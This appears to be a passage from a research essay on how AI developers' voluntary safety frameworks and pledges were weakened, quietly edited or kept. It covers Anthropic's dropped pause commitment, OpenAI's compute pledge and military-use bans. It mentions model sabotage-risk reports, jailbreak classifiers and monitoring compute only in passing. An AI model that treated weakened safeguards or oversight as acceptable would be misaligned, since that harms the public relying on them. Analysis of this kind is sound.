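A larger concern is that a version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, first coded all 710 entries. Zhu then reviewed 244 of them individually and spot-checked 45 of the rest. Later the model repeated the coding three times, and Zhu re-examined the 249 entries on which any repeat disagreed with the existing codes. These reviews reclassified many changes from silent to partially announced, which cut the lenient rate from 53% to 30%, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. The lenient rate is therefore much more sensitive than the strict rate to small judgements about wording.

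Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty entries. Their agreement with Zhu on whether a company had strengthened or weakened a commitment was 0.92, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. Their agreement on how the company had announced the change was only about 0.6, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even a tentative conclusion. Nearly all of these disagreements were over whether a change was announced or only partially announced, and the gap between weakenings and strengthenings depends on that distinction.

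Zhu was the only person to code anything independently, and also wrote the coding rules and had a hypothesis to test. All the models came from Anthropic, one of the companies under study, although Anthropic's own rates were not unusually low. The finding that companies mostly weakened the commitments they changed is fairly solid as a reading of the texts, but the finding that they were less open about weakenings needs human coders to confirm it.

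### Numbers and names that disappeared

Several of the weakenings removed a detail that outsiders could have used to check on the company. For example, one of Google's thresholds concerns models that speed up AI research. In version 2.0 it applied when progress was "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates", and in version 3.0 Google changed this to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". The 2x was only an example, but it showed roughly what Google meant by "substantially". The dates also fixed a baseline. Without one, a company can compare this year's pace with last year's and find little acceleration.

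Another edit to the same sentence may matter more. The old threshold covered a model that could produce such a speed-up or had already done so, while the new one covers only a model that has done so. Google may therefore confirm that a model has crossed the threshold only after research has accelerated, although it also sets separate alert thresholds meant to give earlier warning. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, announced that the company had "sharpened" its definitions but did not mention the removed figure.

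Version 2.0 also named three councils that would review Google's safety decisions. In version 3.0, Google replaced them with "the appropriate governance function". Google also changed its promise that a safety case, its written argument that a model's risks are under control, "will be updated" through further testing and research on threats to say that safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary". Version 3.1 did not restore the 2x, and although Google added a section on governance, it still named no councils.

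Other companies made similar changes.

| Company and year | Earlier commitment | Later commitment | Did the company announce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2025 | Threshold at a large speed-up in AI progress, for example 2x, from 2020–2024 rates | Threshold at a large speed-up from "historical rates" | Partially |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Continue to enable access for outside researchers and governments | Outside evaluation at OpenAI's discretion | No |
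| Anthropic, 2026 | Full assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of further improvements | Risk report every three to six months | Partially |
| Microsoft, 2026 | Discuss improvements every six months | Discuss improvements at least every twelve months | Partially |
| Meta, 2026 | No outside release of a model that tests as high-risk | Release if there is strong evidence that safeguards work | Yes |
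| xAI, 2026 | Dishonesty rate below 50% on a benchmark called MASK | General criteria for acceptable risk | No account |
| Naver, 2026 | Assessment every quarter, or sooner after a sixfold rise in performance | Separate criteria for context, use and impact | Yes |

Most of these commitments were fairly easy to check, at least for someone with access to the company's figures, and in several cases the company replaced a number or a flat rule with a judgement. If commitments erode because they are hard to measure, these should have been among the last to go. The changes fit better with companies weakening the commitments that restrict them most, which are the precise ones.

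Cost doesn't explain every row, though. An internal discussion twice a year costs little, and Microsoft attributed the longer interval to its regulatory obligations. The European code of practice requires companies to assess their frameworks at least once a year, so Microsoft seems to have moved from its own stricter schedule to the legal minimum. If so, an outside rule weakened a voluntary promise even though both were equally easy to check.

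The changes in other rows may reflect what companies learned. The xAI benchmark let a model pass while being dishonest almost half the time, so dropping it removed a precise number but little protection. Anthropic's old trigger relied on effective compute, an estimate that outsiders would have struggled to reproduce, whereas anyone can see whether a report appears on time. Anthropic's change therefore increased legibility, although Zhu counted it as a weakening because the old trigger was gone.

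Meta gave up a simple ban on releasing high-risk models but now demands "strong additional evidence" that safeguards will withstand attack. A reader who knew the test result and saw the model released could have told that Meta had broken the ban, but would also have to judge the evidence to tell whether it had broken the new rule.

These rows are a selection of striking cases. They show that easily checked commitments can erode, but not that such commitments erode more often than others.

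### When a rival releases without safeguards

The most direct support for the idea that competitive costs weaken safety commitments comes from clauses that let a company relax its requirements in response to a rival's actions. In version 2 of its framework, OpenAI added that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (*Updating our Preparedness Framework*). OpenAI would first confirm that the danger had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, assess that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

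Google's version 3.0 contains a related provision, which Google justifies by reasoning that if other public models are equally capable and poorly protected, releasing its own adds little further risk. Stelling and colleagues found no such provision in version 2.0. In its own version 3.0, Anthropic also made some commitments depend on its competitors, and it explained its reasons at length.

These clauses depend on what competitors do, as the cost explanation predicts, and not on whether anyone can measure the company's safety. But adding such a clause shows only that a company expects competitive pressure, not that it has given in. If OpenAI did give in, its promise of a public acknowledgement would make that easier to notice, since outsiders could see the company weaken a safeguard and check whether it had said why.

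Stelling and colleagues report a concern that standards of this kind could weaken together. One company could release a dangerous model with weak safeguards. A second could then relax its own safeguards but keep them slightly stronger than the first's. A third could look at both models, conclude that its own would add little risk, and release it with weak safeguards too. Each would have followed its framework, and the public would face three poorly protected models instead of one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has made the opposite point, that a company with fixed thresholds could lose out to competitors that proceed with weaker safeguards.

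OpenAI listed the competitor clause in its changelog, so Zhu counted it as announced. The changelog omitted a footnote in the same document, under which a model adapted from one below the "High" threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures. Mowshowitz had independently noticed the changelog's gaps and advised readers in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* not to rely on it.

Some commitments that seem to be missing may also have reappeared elsewhere. In May 2026 OpenAI published a companion document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet the new laws in California and Europe. Zhu did not consult it for this comparison because it appeared thirteen months after version 2.

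xAI gave no account of any of its revisions. In February 2025 it had committed to letting outside experts try to break its safeguards. By August, according to Stelling and colleagues, it said only that it "may" give such experts unredacted versions of its publications. It had also committed to notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases, and this too became something it "may" do.

### Edits without a new version number

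A company can also change its framework without issuing a new version. Zhu found nine files that companies had replaced without changing the version label. Most of the edits were trivial, such as a corrected surname or a repaired link, but Meta made two material changes when it replaced a file in March 2025. It deleted words that had made the framework cover models matching the most advanced ones, and it changed the condition under which it would withhold a model. Both documents were labeled version 1.1, so two people reading that version could have seen different commitments.

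The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, runs the AI Policy Watchtower, which monitors AI companies' policy documents and logs changes, including unannounced ones. The group found, for example, that Anthropic had removed from its transparency website several commitments it made with the Biden administration in 2023. According to OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website*, these included pledges to share information about managing AI risks and to research bias and discrimination. Commitments about AI-generated sexual abuse images remained on the site.

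The commitments that Anthropic removed were vaguer than many in its safety framework, which would fit the claim that hard-to-measure promises are dropped first. They also belonged to an arrangement with a previous government, so politics is at least as likely an explanation. The company may also still honour the pledges it removed from its website. A log of this kind is useful for finding cases but can't show how common they are, because it doesn't count the commitments that stayed the same.

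### Whether measurable commitments lasted longer

Zhu did not test whether commitments that are easy to measure survived better than others. The study's closest comparison divides the changes into nine subjects, including the scope of testing, thresholds, disclosure, security and governance. Changes to governance had the highest strict rate (78%), and changes to the scope of testing had the lowest (46%).

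These rates show how openly companies described their changes, not how often commitments on each subject survived. Zhu drew no conclusion from the differences between subjects. They don't establish that companies are quieter about matters that are harder to measure, even though governance arrangements sound vaguer than a list of tests. The breakdown doesn't separate weakenings from strengthenings, and with nine subjects there are 36 possible pairs to compare, so some large gaps would appear by chance. Governance had the most material changes, 86, and the involvement of outsiders had the fewest, 20, but that may only mean that the frameworks contained more promises about governance.

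A commitment's subject is also a poor guide to how easily anyone can check it. Google's three named councils and its later "appropriate governance function" both concern governance, but only the councils were easy to identify. Similarly, a threshold can be a number or a matter of judgement.

A proper test is possible because Zhu published the full coding sheet. Researchers could take the 536 commitments in the older versions and ask people who don't know what happened to them to rate how hard each would be to check and how much it would cost to keep. They could then see whether, among commitments of similar cost, the harder-to-check ones survived less often than the easier-to-check ones.

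Comparing the text of successive versions would make vague commitments look more durable than they are, since a company can loosen them in practice without changing the wording. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company might also strengthen its internal procedures while simplifying the public document, which a comparison of texts would count as a weakening.

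## Anthropic's pause commitment and its later training delay

Zhu compared what companies wrote, which can differ from what they do. Anthropic's case allows a comparison of the two. In February 2026, the company dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards fell behind, and explained why at length. Nine months later, it announced that it had postponed training its next model in order to work on safety.

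### The promise in 2023

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. It sorted AI models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs. Anthropic's models were then at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Each level required its own safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy.

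Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its models outgrew its safeguards. It would test a model after every fourfold rise in effective compute and at least every three months. The tests would trigger early enough to leave a sixfold safety margin. If a model triggered a test before the next level's security was ready, Anthropic would stop training and investigate. Training could resume only once the company had shown that the test was too cautious or put the security in place. If the model had already reached the next level, Anthropic would lock down the weights and consider deleting them.

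The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It wrote in a footnote that a catastrophic risk from other companies' models "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to" pose one. It allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic would then loosen its restrictions only in consultation with governments, and would make its case publicly as far as possible.

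Anthropic drew attention to this promise. At the launch, it wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety fell behind. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, it called the pause commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of a policy it was adopting unilaterally.

### Looser versions before 2026

The promise had already changed before Anthropic dropped it.

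| Version | When Anthropic would hold back | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Whenever its models outgrow the safeguards for their level | An extreme emergency, such as a reckless rogue state |
| 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to May 2025) | Whenever it lacks safeguards that keep the risk acceptable | Another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards |
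| 3.0 (February 2026) | When it has a clear lead, or when all its close competitors have strong safeguards | It stops believing that it has a significant lead |
| 3.1 to 3.4 (April to July 2026) | As in 3.0, and it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases | As in 3.0 |

In version 2.0, Anthropic still described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards, but it widened the exception. GovAI points out that Anthropic could now lower its safeguards because of an ordinary competitor, whereas the first version had required something like a rogue state. Anthropic promised that if it lowered them, it would invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

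Version 2.0 also lengthened the three-month testing interval to six months and dropped the sixfold safety margin. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late. It also admitted that its tests in one field had not been designed to establish the sixfold margin, which nobody could yet predict with confidence.

Anthropic gave up the margin because it could not measure it, as the claim about hard measurement predicts. The three-month interval, by contrast, was very easy to check. Anthropic said it changed the interval because the deadline had "forced teams to prioritize conducting frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing". If this account is right, the multitask problem arose within safety work, as a deadline that anyone could check drew effort away from the quality of the tests, and the looser promise may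 have made the company safer. But Anthropic had just missed the deadline, so it had a motive to believe this.

Version 2.2, of 14 May 2025, narrowed the security required at ASL-3. Anthropic no longer had to protect its weights against sophisticated insiders, meaning staff who had or could request access to the systems that handle the weights. It argued that so few employees could steal a model that the change hardly affected the risk. Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 safeguards that month. The timing suggests that the burden of compliance played a part in the change, but the remaining requirements were still demanding, and Anthropic expected them to occupy 5–10% of its employees.

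### Version 3.0 and after

In version 3.0, Anthropic separated what it would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do. It moved two requirements to the second list: security strong enough to stop a foreign government from stealing a model, and a strong case that a highly capable model would not cause a catastrophe.

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. In the first, it has or is about to have a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one too. In the second, strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model can demonstrate that catastrophic risk is contained, while Anthropic's safeguards fall short of theirs.

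These conditions are harder to check than the old ones. An outsider would have to know what rival companies had trained in private, and Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether the conditions apply. They also depend on the definition of "highly capable", which Anthropic has revised twice since version 3.0. In that version, a model qualified if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018–2024, into one. Under version 3.4, a model qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include the automation of research. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

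The new pause commitment is harder to check than the old one, which is the opposite of what we would expect if legibility pressure had driven the change. The parts of version 3.0 that outsiders can easily check are its schedule of risk reports and its published safety goals. One of the first goals was to launch ambitious research projects on security. Less than six weeks later, Anthropic announced that it had launched them, and it replaced the goal with more detailed ones. It is easy to verify that a project has started, but that is little evidence of how secure the company is. Other goals require results, such as finding more weaknesses through internal testing than the hundreds of outsiders the company pays to look for them.

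Anthropic kept its ASL-3 safeguards, which include classifiers (programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content) and controls on who can access the model's weights. It promised to maintain protections at least as strong, whatever its competitors did. GovAI stresses that version 3.0 did not lower any existing safeguard and weakened only promises about the future.

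In April 2026, Anthropic added the sentence about strongly considering a pause. It called this a clarification, saying it had always been free to pause. Over two and a half years, its duty to pause had become an option. Other small revisions strengthened some commitments and weakened others. Version 3.2 allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request an outside review of the risk reports, and METR has since examined part of one. Version 3.4 required Anthropic to disclose any redactions in its public reports, but guaranteed the full text to only 200 employees instead of everyone with regular clearance.

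### Thresholds that nobody could settle

The first reason Anthropic gave for the change was that its capability levels were hard to measure. It wrote that they had turned out to be "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models had come close to some of the levels, and the company couldn't tell whether they had crossed them.

Biological weapons are its main example. Anthropic's models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low. But passing a quick test doesn't show that someone could use the model to build a weapon. To find out, Anthropic supported a large trial in a wet lab, where people work with real biological materials. The results were still ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

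On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automated AI research, because it could not fully do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic added that this, too, was getting harder to establish and required judgements "more subjective than we would like". If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to explain in writing how it had reduced the risk from models with harmful goals to an acceptable level.

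Two weeks later, version 3.0 abolished the threshold. The timing looks convenient for Anthropic, but the company had published a report with its February announcement on the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage its work, as it had promised to do for models of that strength.

Ambiguity alone can't explain the loosening, because the old policy required Anthropic to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was safely below it. Anthropic adopted the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 for this reason, without knowing whether they were necessary. Difficulty in measuring risk therefore made the old commitment stricter, since Anthropic would have to adopt expensive safeguards even for models that might not need them.

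### The cost of stopping alone

How much this mattered depended on what the next safeguards would cost. Anthropic wrote that it had put the ASL-3 safeguards in place alone and "at reasonable costs", but higher levels might require security against the most capable governments. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which called its top security standard "currently not possible" and said meeting it would probably require help from national security agencies.

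Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, has said the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the higher thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to achieve the necessary security in that time without pausing, possibly for years, or slowing down almost as much. He thought either would be a mistake for Anthropic, because a company that stopped alone would look alarmist while its rivals found it easier to raise money and recruit staff.

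Comparing the two sets of safeguards roughly tests the rival explanations. Anthropic was unsure whether its models had crossed the thresholds at either level, yet it kept the safeguards it could afford and dropped its unilateral promise to implement those it could not. This favours cost as the explanation. The test is imperfect because the higher safeguards were also harder to check, since Anthropic had never clearly defined them.

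Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act, so that strict safeguards would no longer put it at a disadvantage. But the results were ambiguous and persuaded few people, so strict safeguards still put Anthropic at a disadvantage. Clear results might not have worked either, since Anthropic also blames a political climate that had come to favour competitiveness and growth over safety.

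The competitive explanation relies partly on a forecast, because Anthropic gave up the promise before finding out what it would lose by keeping it. The company wrote that the collective action problem it feared "has not yet arisen".

Anthropic could have kept the promise in name by defining the higher safeguards to be easy to meet, but it decided that this would undermine the policy's intended spirit. If it had done so, a reader comparing versions would have found a commitment that looked more complete even though it protected less. Because Anthropic dropped the promise openly, outsiders could at least see what had been removed.

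### Which targets changed the company's work

Karnofsky presents the revision mainly as a correction of design flaws. He argues that the old policy worked well when its targets were difficult but achievable. The best example is resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Anthropic had to run its classifiers on every relevant product, handle complaints when they blocked harmless requests, and make sure companies reselling its models used the classifiers too. Many of the people involved had other priorities. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have achieved the same resistance without something very like the policy.

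Karnofsky says the ASL-3 security standard had mixed results because people interpreted it differently. Some read it as achievable but not ambitious, while others read it as ambitious but out of reach. It led the company to hire more security staff and limit how quickly data could leave its systems, though he is unsure that this was the best use of effort. He thought the higher levels were so far out of reach that they made planning worse.

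He also thought they made it harder to assess risk honestly. As GovAI summarises the argument, declaring that a model had crossed a higher threshold could have forced Anthropic to adopt very costly safeguards or pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. The police officers in Muller's example downgraded crimes for a similar reason. There is no evidence that Anthropic misjudged a model for this reason, but the incentive was strongest where the evidence was most ambiguous. Removing the penalty should make it easier for the company to admit that a model is dangerous, but it also allows the company to continue development after admitting it.

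Karnofsky still thinks a unilateral pause could be right in some circumstances, and he has written a private document about when he would favour one. He has little confidence that anyone could set out those circumstances in advance as a workable rule, because so much would depend on the political situation and on who would find the evidence convincing. His doubt is the best evidence in this case that difficulty of measurement was a cause, since he was in charge of the revision and opposed a written trigger partly because he did not think he could specify a good one.

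It is difficult to tell whether Anthropic dropped promises because it learned they were mistakes or because they harmed its business. Karnofsky says that he wants the greatest reduction in risk for each unit of harm to the business. By that standard, a promise that badly harms the business is a poor one unless it greatly reduces risk, so a company that applies the standard will tend to conclude that the promises that harmed its business most were mistakes. That conclusion may be correct, but Anthropic would probably have dropped the same promises if it had been thinking only about its competitors.

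### A promise its author can rewrite

Critics object that Anthropic had encouraged people to rely on the promise. One critic recalled employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company to the mast, as Ulysses had his crew bind him so that he could not steer toward the Sirens when he heard them sing. Other critics said that people had made career decisions because of the commitment.

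Their case rests mainly on the comparison with Ulysses, who asked to be tied up because he knew he would later want to be free. Competition was similarly foreseeable in 2023, and Anthropic had addressed it in writing, rejecting rivals' dangerous models as an excuse and committing to plan its finances for a pause. It had also told readers to expect mostly "incremental" updates. It then removed the promise before its models reached the levels where keeping it would have been most expensive. If a company can rewrite a promise whenever it becomes inconvenient, outsiders can learn from it only what the company intends today.

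In the company's defence, the policy had always allowed revision with the board's approval. Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023, says he hoped they would speed up work on safeguards and prepare the way for regulation, and that a voluntary pause was never one of their main goals. He wishes the first version had not sounded so much like a unilateral commitment. He also accepts that the change shows regulators that they cannot leave safety to the companies.

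Some defenders also point out that an escape clause made the commitment conditional from the start. This defence is weak for the 2023 version, because its exception covered an imminent catastrophe, not commercial competition. Anthropic would have had to consult governments about an actual emergency to use that exception, but it needed only the board's approval, after consulting the trust, to delete the promise.

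Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote GovAI's assessment, disliked version 3.0 at first and became more positive as they studied it. They describe three options that Anthropic had:

- It could have kept the commitment and paused when necessary, which would have meant falling behind.
- It could have kept the commitment and used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little to the existing risk.
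- It could drop the commitment, explain why and offer something else in return.

They prefer the third, because they think it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep a commitment it won't follow. They particularly value the risk reports because these also cover some models Anthropic uses only internally. But they note that the company still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and they worry that other companies will weaken their policies without offering anything in return. They also think Anthropic could have made more commitments that did not depend on its rivals, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals.

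Their case for the third option depends on the assumption that Anthropic would not have paused, and they already thought a pause was unlikely. The list also leaves out a fourth option, keeping the old policy until a model forced the choice. Karnofsky thought this option was defensible but decided against it, partly because staff could not plan around achievable and unachievable goals at the same time.

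### The delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, chief executive Dario Amodei announced that the company had postponed work on its next model. News reports differed on what it had postponed. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) described a pause in the model's release but also reported that Anthropic had pushed back its training. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) described a delay to pretraining, the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from very large amounts of data.

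Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that Anthropic had moved the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The passage, which StanislavKrym (2026) reproduced in full in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, does not mention a release. The later start will probably delay the model's release, but Anthropic was not holding back a finished model.

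Amodei explained that Anthropic had decided to require better security and alignment (how reliably a model behaves as its developers intend) for its next generation of models than it had at the time. He said no safety or security incident had prompted the decision. Nolan reports that Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders.

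Anthropic judged that its safeguards were not good enough for its next model and waited, which is close to what the 2023 policy would have required. Nothing in the passage suggests that the current policy obliged it to wait. When Anthropic assessed the old policy in February, it credited the policy with better safeguards and did not mention a pause. Anthropic's wording and conduct had moved in opposite directions, so counting deleted commitments would give a misleading picture of what the company was willing to do.

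The delay is also evidence against both main explanations for erosion. Anthropic gave time and staff to the quality of a model's alignment, which is one of the hardest goals to measure. If hard-to-measure goals always lost out, it would have been among the first to suffer. Anthropic also would not have waited if competition ruled out unilateral restraint. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is about half the lead of a company that is three months ahead.

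There are reasons to discount this. Six weeks is far less than the years of pausing that Karnofsky thought the higher safeguards might require, so Anthropic may simply be willing to accept a moderate competitive setback but not an enormous one. The delay may also have set Anthropic back less than it appeared to. One reader of StanislavKrym's post suggested that OpenAI had slowed down by about as much because of its own safety problems that autumn, and that Chinese companies were falling behind. If so, the delay fits the competitive explanation well, since a company loses less ground by holding back when its rivals are slower too.

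Another reader asked whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and been about to spend the time refining them anyway. A third replied that faking such a public statement would be risky because an employee could expose it. That argument is reasonable, but it relies on insiders. Outsiders can see when a company misses an announced release date, but not when it would otherwise have started training a model.

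Critics of Anthropic's speed were only partly satisfied. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomed Amodei's essay as a step in the right direction but argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and probably an agreement with China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that hurts the company and sometimes does not. Amodei also wants the law to require companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one, and Anthropic will try a 14-day wait.

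### How investors reacted

Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement, according to Nolan. If investors had mainly feared that Anthropic would fall behind, the price should have dropped. They may have thought that better security protected the company's most valuable asset, or that a company able to spare six weeks must be well ahead.

The rise is weak evidence that investors reward caution, because it was a single price movement on one morning and other news could have caused it. Rumours had spread over the preceding weekend that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to break encryption, though the company had not confirmed them and some experts doubted them. The delay also did not make Anthropic miss a release date or an earnings forecast. A delay that held back a finished product and reduced the next quarter's revenue would be a harder test.

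Amodei continues to reject a general pause as "infeasible and undesirable", but he also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This is a pause commitment of a kind, but it depends entirely on what the company believes, whereas the 2023 version at least specified tests and a schedule. The length of the current delay also depends on the company's own judgement, because Anthropic said it would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

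## AI company pledges that were easy to check

Outsiders can hardly check Anthropic's judgement of its own safeguards, but AI companies have also made pledges that are easier to check because they include a number, a date or a flat prohibition. If those pledges eroded too, difficulty of measurement cannot be the only cause.

### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI formed a team called Superalignment to find out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. In *Introducing Superalignment*, the company promised this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is processing capacity, mostly from specialised chips that product teams also want.

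By May 2024 OpenAI had disbanded its Superalignment team, which had about 25 members. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said it never received anything close to that share. Researchers could ask for extra chips between OpenAI's quarterly compute budget reviews, but executives routinely turned the team down. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May and wrote that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

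Five of Kahn's sources said access to compute got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, as a board member, voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Another said the shortage had existed since the team's first days. All of them spoke anonymously and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn, so only one side's account is public. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a second-hand summary of a New Yorker investigation, gives the team's share as 1–2% of compute, without specifying the total.

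OpenAI pledged a fifth of the compute it had secured by July 2023. It did not disclose that amount, and it went on acquiring chips. If, to use invented figures, it had secured 100 units by then and used 1,000 over the next four years, the pledge would come to 20 units, or 2% of the compute it used. Someone who took the pledge to mean a fifth of all its compute would expect 200 units.

The schedule was just as unclear. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether to expect 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. If the third schedule was the intended one, OpenAI has until July 2027, and nobody could have shown in 2024 that it had broken the pledge.

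In a July 2024 letter, five U.S. senators asked whether OpenAI planned to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to AI safety research and, if not, what the percentage was. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, replied that OpenAI would continue to uphold its 20% promise, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024), so the question about the actual percentage did not apply. Kwon added that OpenAI had always meant the compute for safety work across the company. NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers* includes a post in which Altman restated the pledge.

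| Version | 20% of what | For what | Over what period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement, July 2023 | Compute secured by then | Aligning superintelligence | Four years |
| Kwon's letter, July 2024 | Compute it had secured | AI safety across the company | Multiple years |
| Altman's post, August 2024 | "The computing resources" | Safety across the company | None given |

Each time OpenAI restated the pledge, it kept the 20% figure but loosened most of the other terms. Part of its defence is sound, because in the original announcement OpenAI did expect many teams to contribute. But it also described the new work as an addition to its existing efforts to make products like ChatGPT safe, and the later wording would let those efforts count. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) put the computing power needed for monitoring its models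 at roughly 20% of that used to run the monitored models. Although this figure measures something different from the pledge's 20%, monitoring would probably count toward the pledge as Altman restated it, but probably not as OpenAI first made it.

Two informed outsiders could disagree about whether OpenAI kept the best-known numerical pledge in AI safety, so it is a poor fit for a comparison group of easily checked pledges.

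Difficulty of measurement is a weak explanation for the refusals, though, because the executives who turned down the team's requests were the people best placed to know how much compute it had. They had other uses for the chips, and Kahn's sources thought that after Sutskever's departure nobody on the team had enough influence to argue for its share. The payoff from alignment research is hard to measure, which must have weakened the team's case when it competed with products for compute each quarter. Outsiders couldn't see how much compute the team had, but this mattered mostly afterwards, when OpenAI could go on affirming the promise without publishing a figure.

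### Deleted bans on military use

OpenAI's usage policy once prohibited "military and warfare" uses. In January 2024 the company deleted those words, and the news site The Intercept reported the change two days later. OpenAI kept a rule against using its services to harm people or develop weapons. It said it wanted principles that were easy to remember and apply. It also wanted to allow national security work it considered beneficial, such as cybersecurity tools it was developing with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It said the old wording had left it unclear whether such work was permitted.

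In 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, Google published a list of AI applications it would not pursue, including weapons, and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Google removed the list in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a Google executive, wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security. Google now promises human oversight and due diligence to keep its work in line with international law and human rights.

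In both cases a flat prohibition gave way to something that requires judgement, which is the reverse of what legibility pressure should produce. Anyone could compare the old page with the new one. (Checking whether a company obeyed its ban was harder, since military contracts can be secret, and it took employees to draw attention to the drone project.)

Cost is a better explanation for why the companies dropped these pledges, which were easy to check. In June 2025 OpenAI won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, which the old wording of its policy would almost certainly have ruled out. Google kept its own expensive ban for nearly seven years and dropped it only after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all lifted similar restrictions and opened their models to defence work.

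OpenAI complained that the wording was unclear, which gives some support to the explanation that it changed the pledge because it had learned something. But an exception for defensive cybersecurity would have cleared up the wording, and the company deleted the whole phrase instead. Executives may also have changed their minds about working with armed forces for reasons unrelated to cost or to anything they had learned about safety.

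### Late safety documents and xAI's deadline

Refusing military work costs a company sales, but publishing a safety document is cheap and easy to check. So neither of the main explanations for broken pledges, cost and difficulty of checking, predicts that companies will fail to publish one.

Several pledges that were easy to check have failed anyway. Google published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro in mid-April 2025, about three weeks after releasing the model. xAI released Grok 4 that July and its model card six weeks later. OpenAI published no system card (its name for a model card) for GPT-4.1, saying the model was not at the frontier. Google and OpenAI had promised the White House in 2023 that they would publish safety reports on significant new models, but the pledge set no deadline and left room to argue over which models were significant. A company could therefore publish late and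 deny that it had broken the pledge.

xAI had less room for argument. In February 2025 it published a draft safety framework and said it would issue a revised version within three months. The Midas Project pointed out in May that the deadline had passed. The framework appeared on 20 August, more than three months late.

The cost explanation could still hold for the model cards. Writing a card costs little, but if it isn't ready on release day, the company has to hold back a finished product while rivals sell theirs, or break its promise. Cost doesn't explain xAI's missed deadline for its framework, because no product release depended on it. That case looks more like the benefit corporations Murray studied, most of which did not publish a cheap annual report that hardly anyone was going to ask for.

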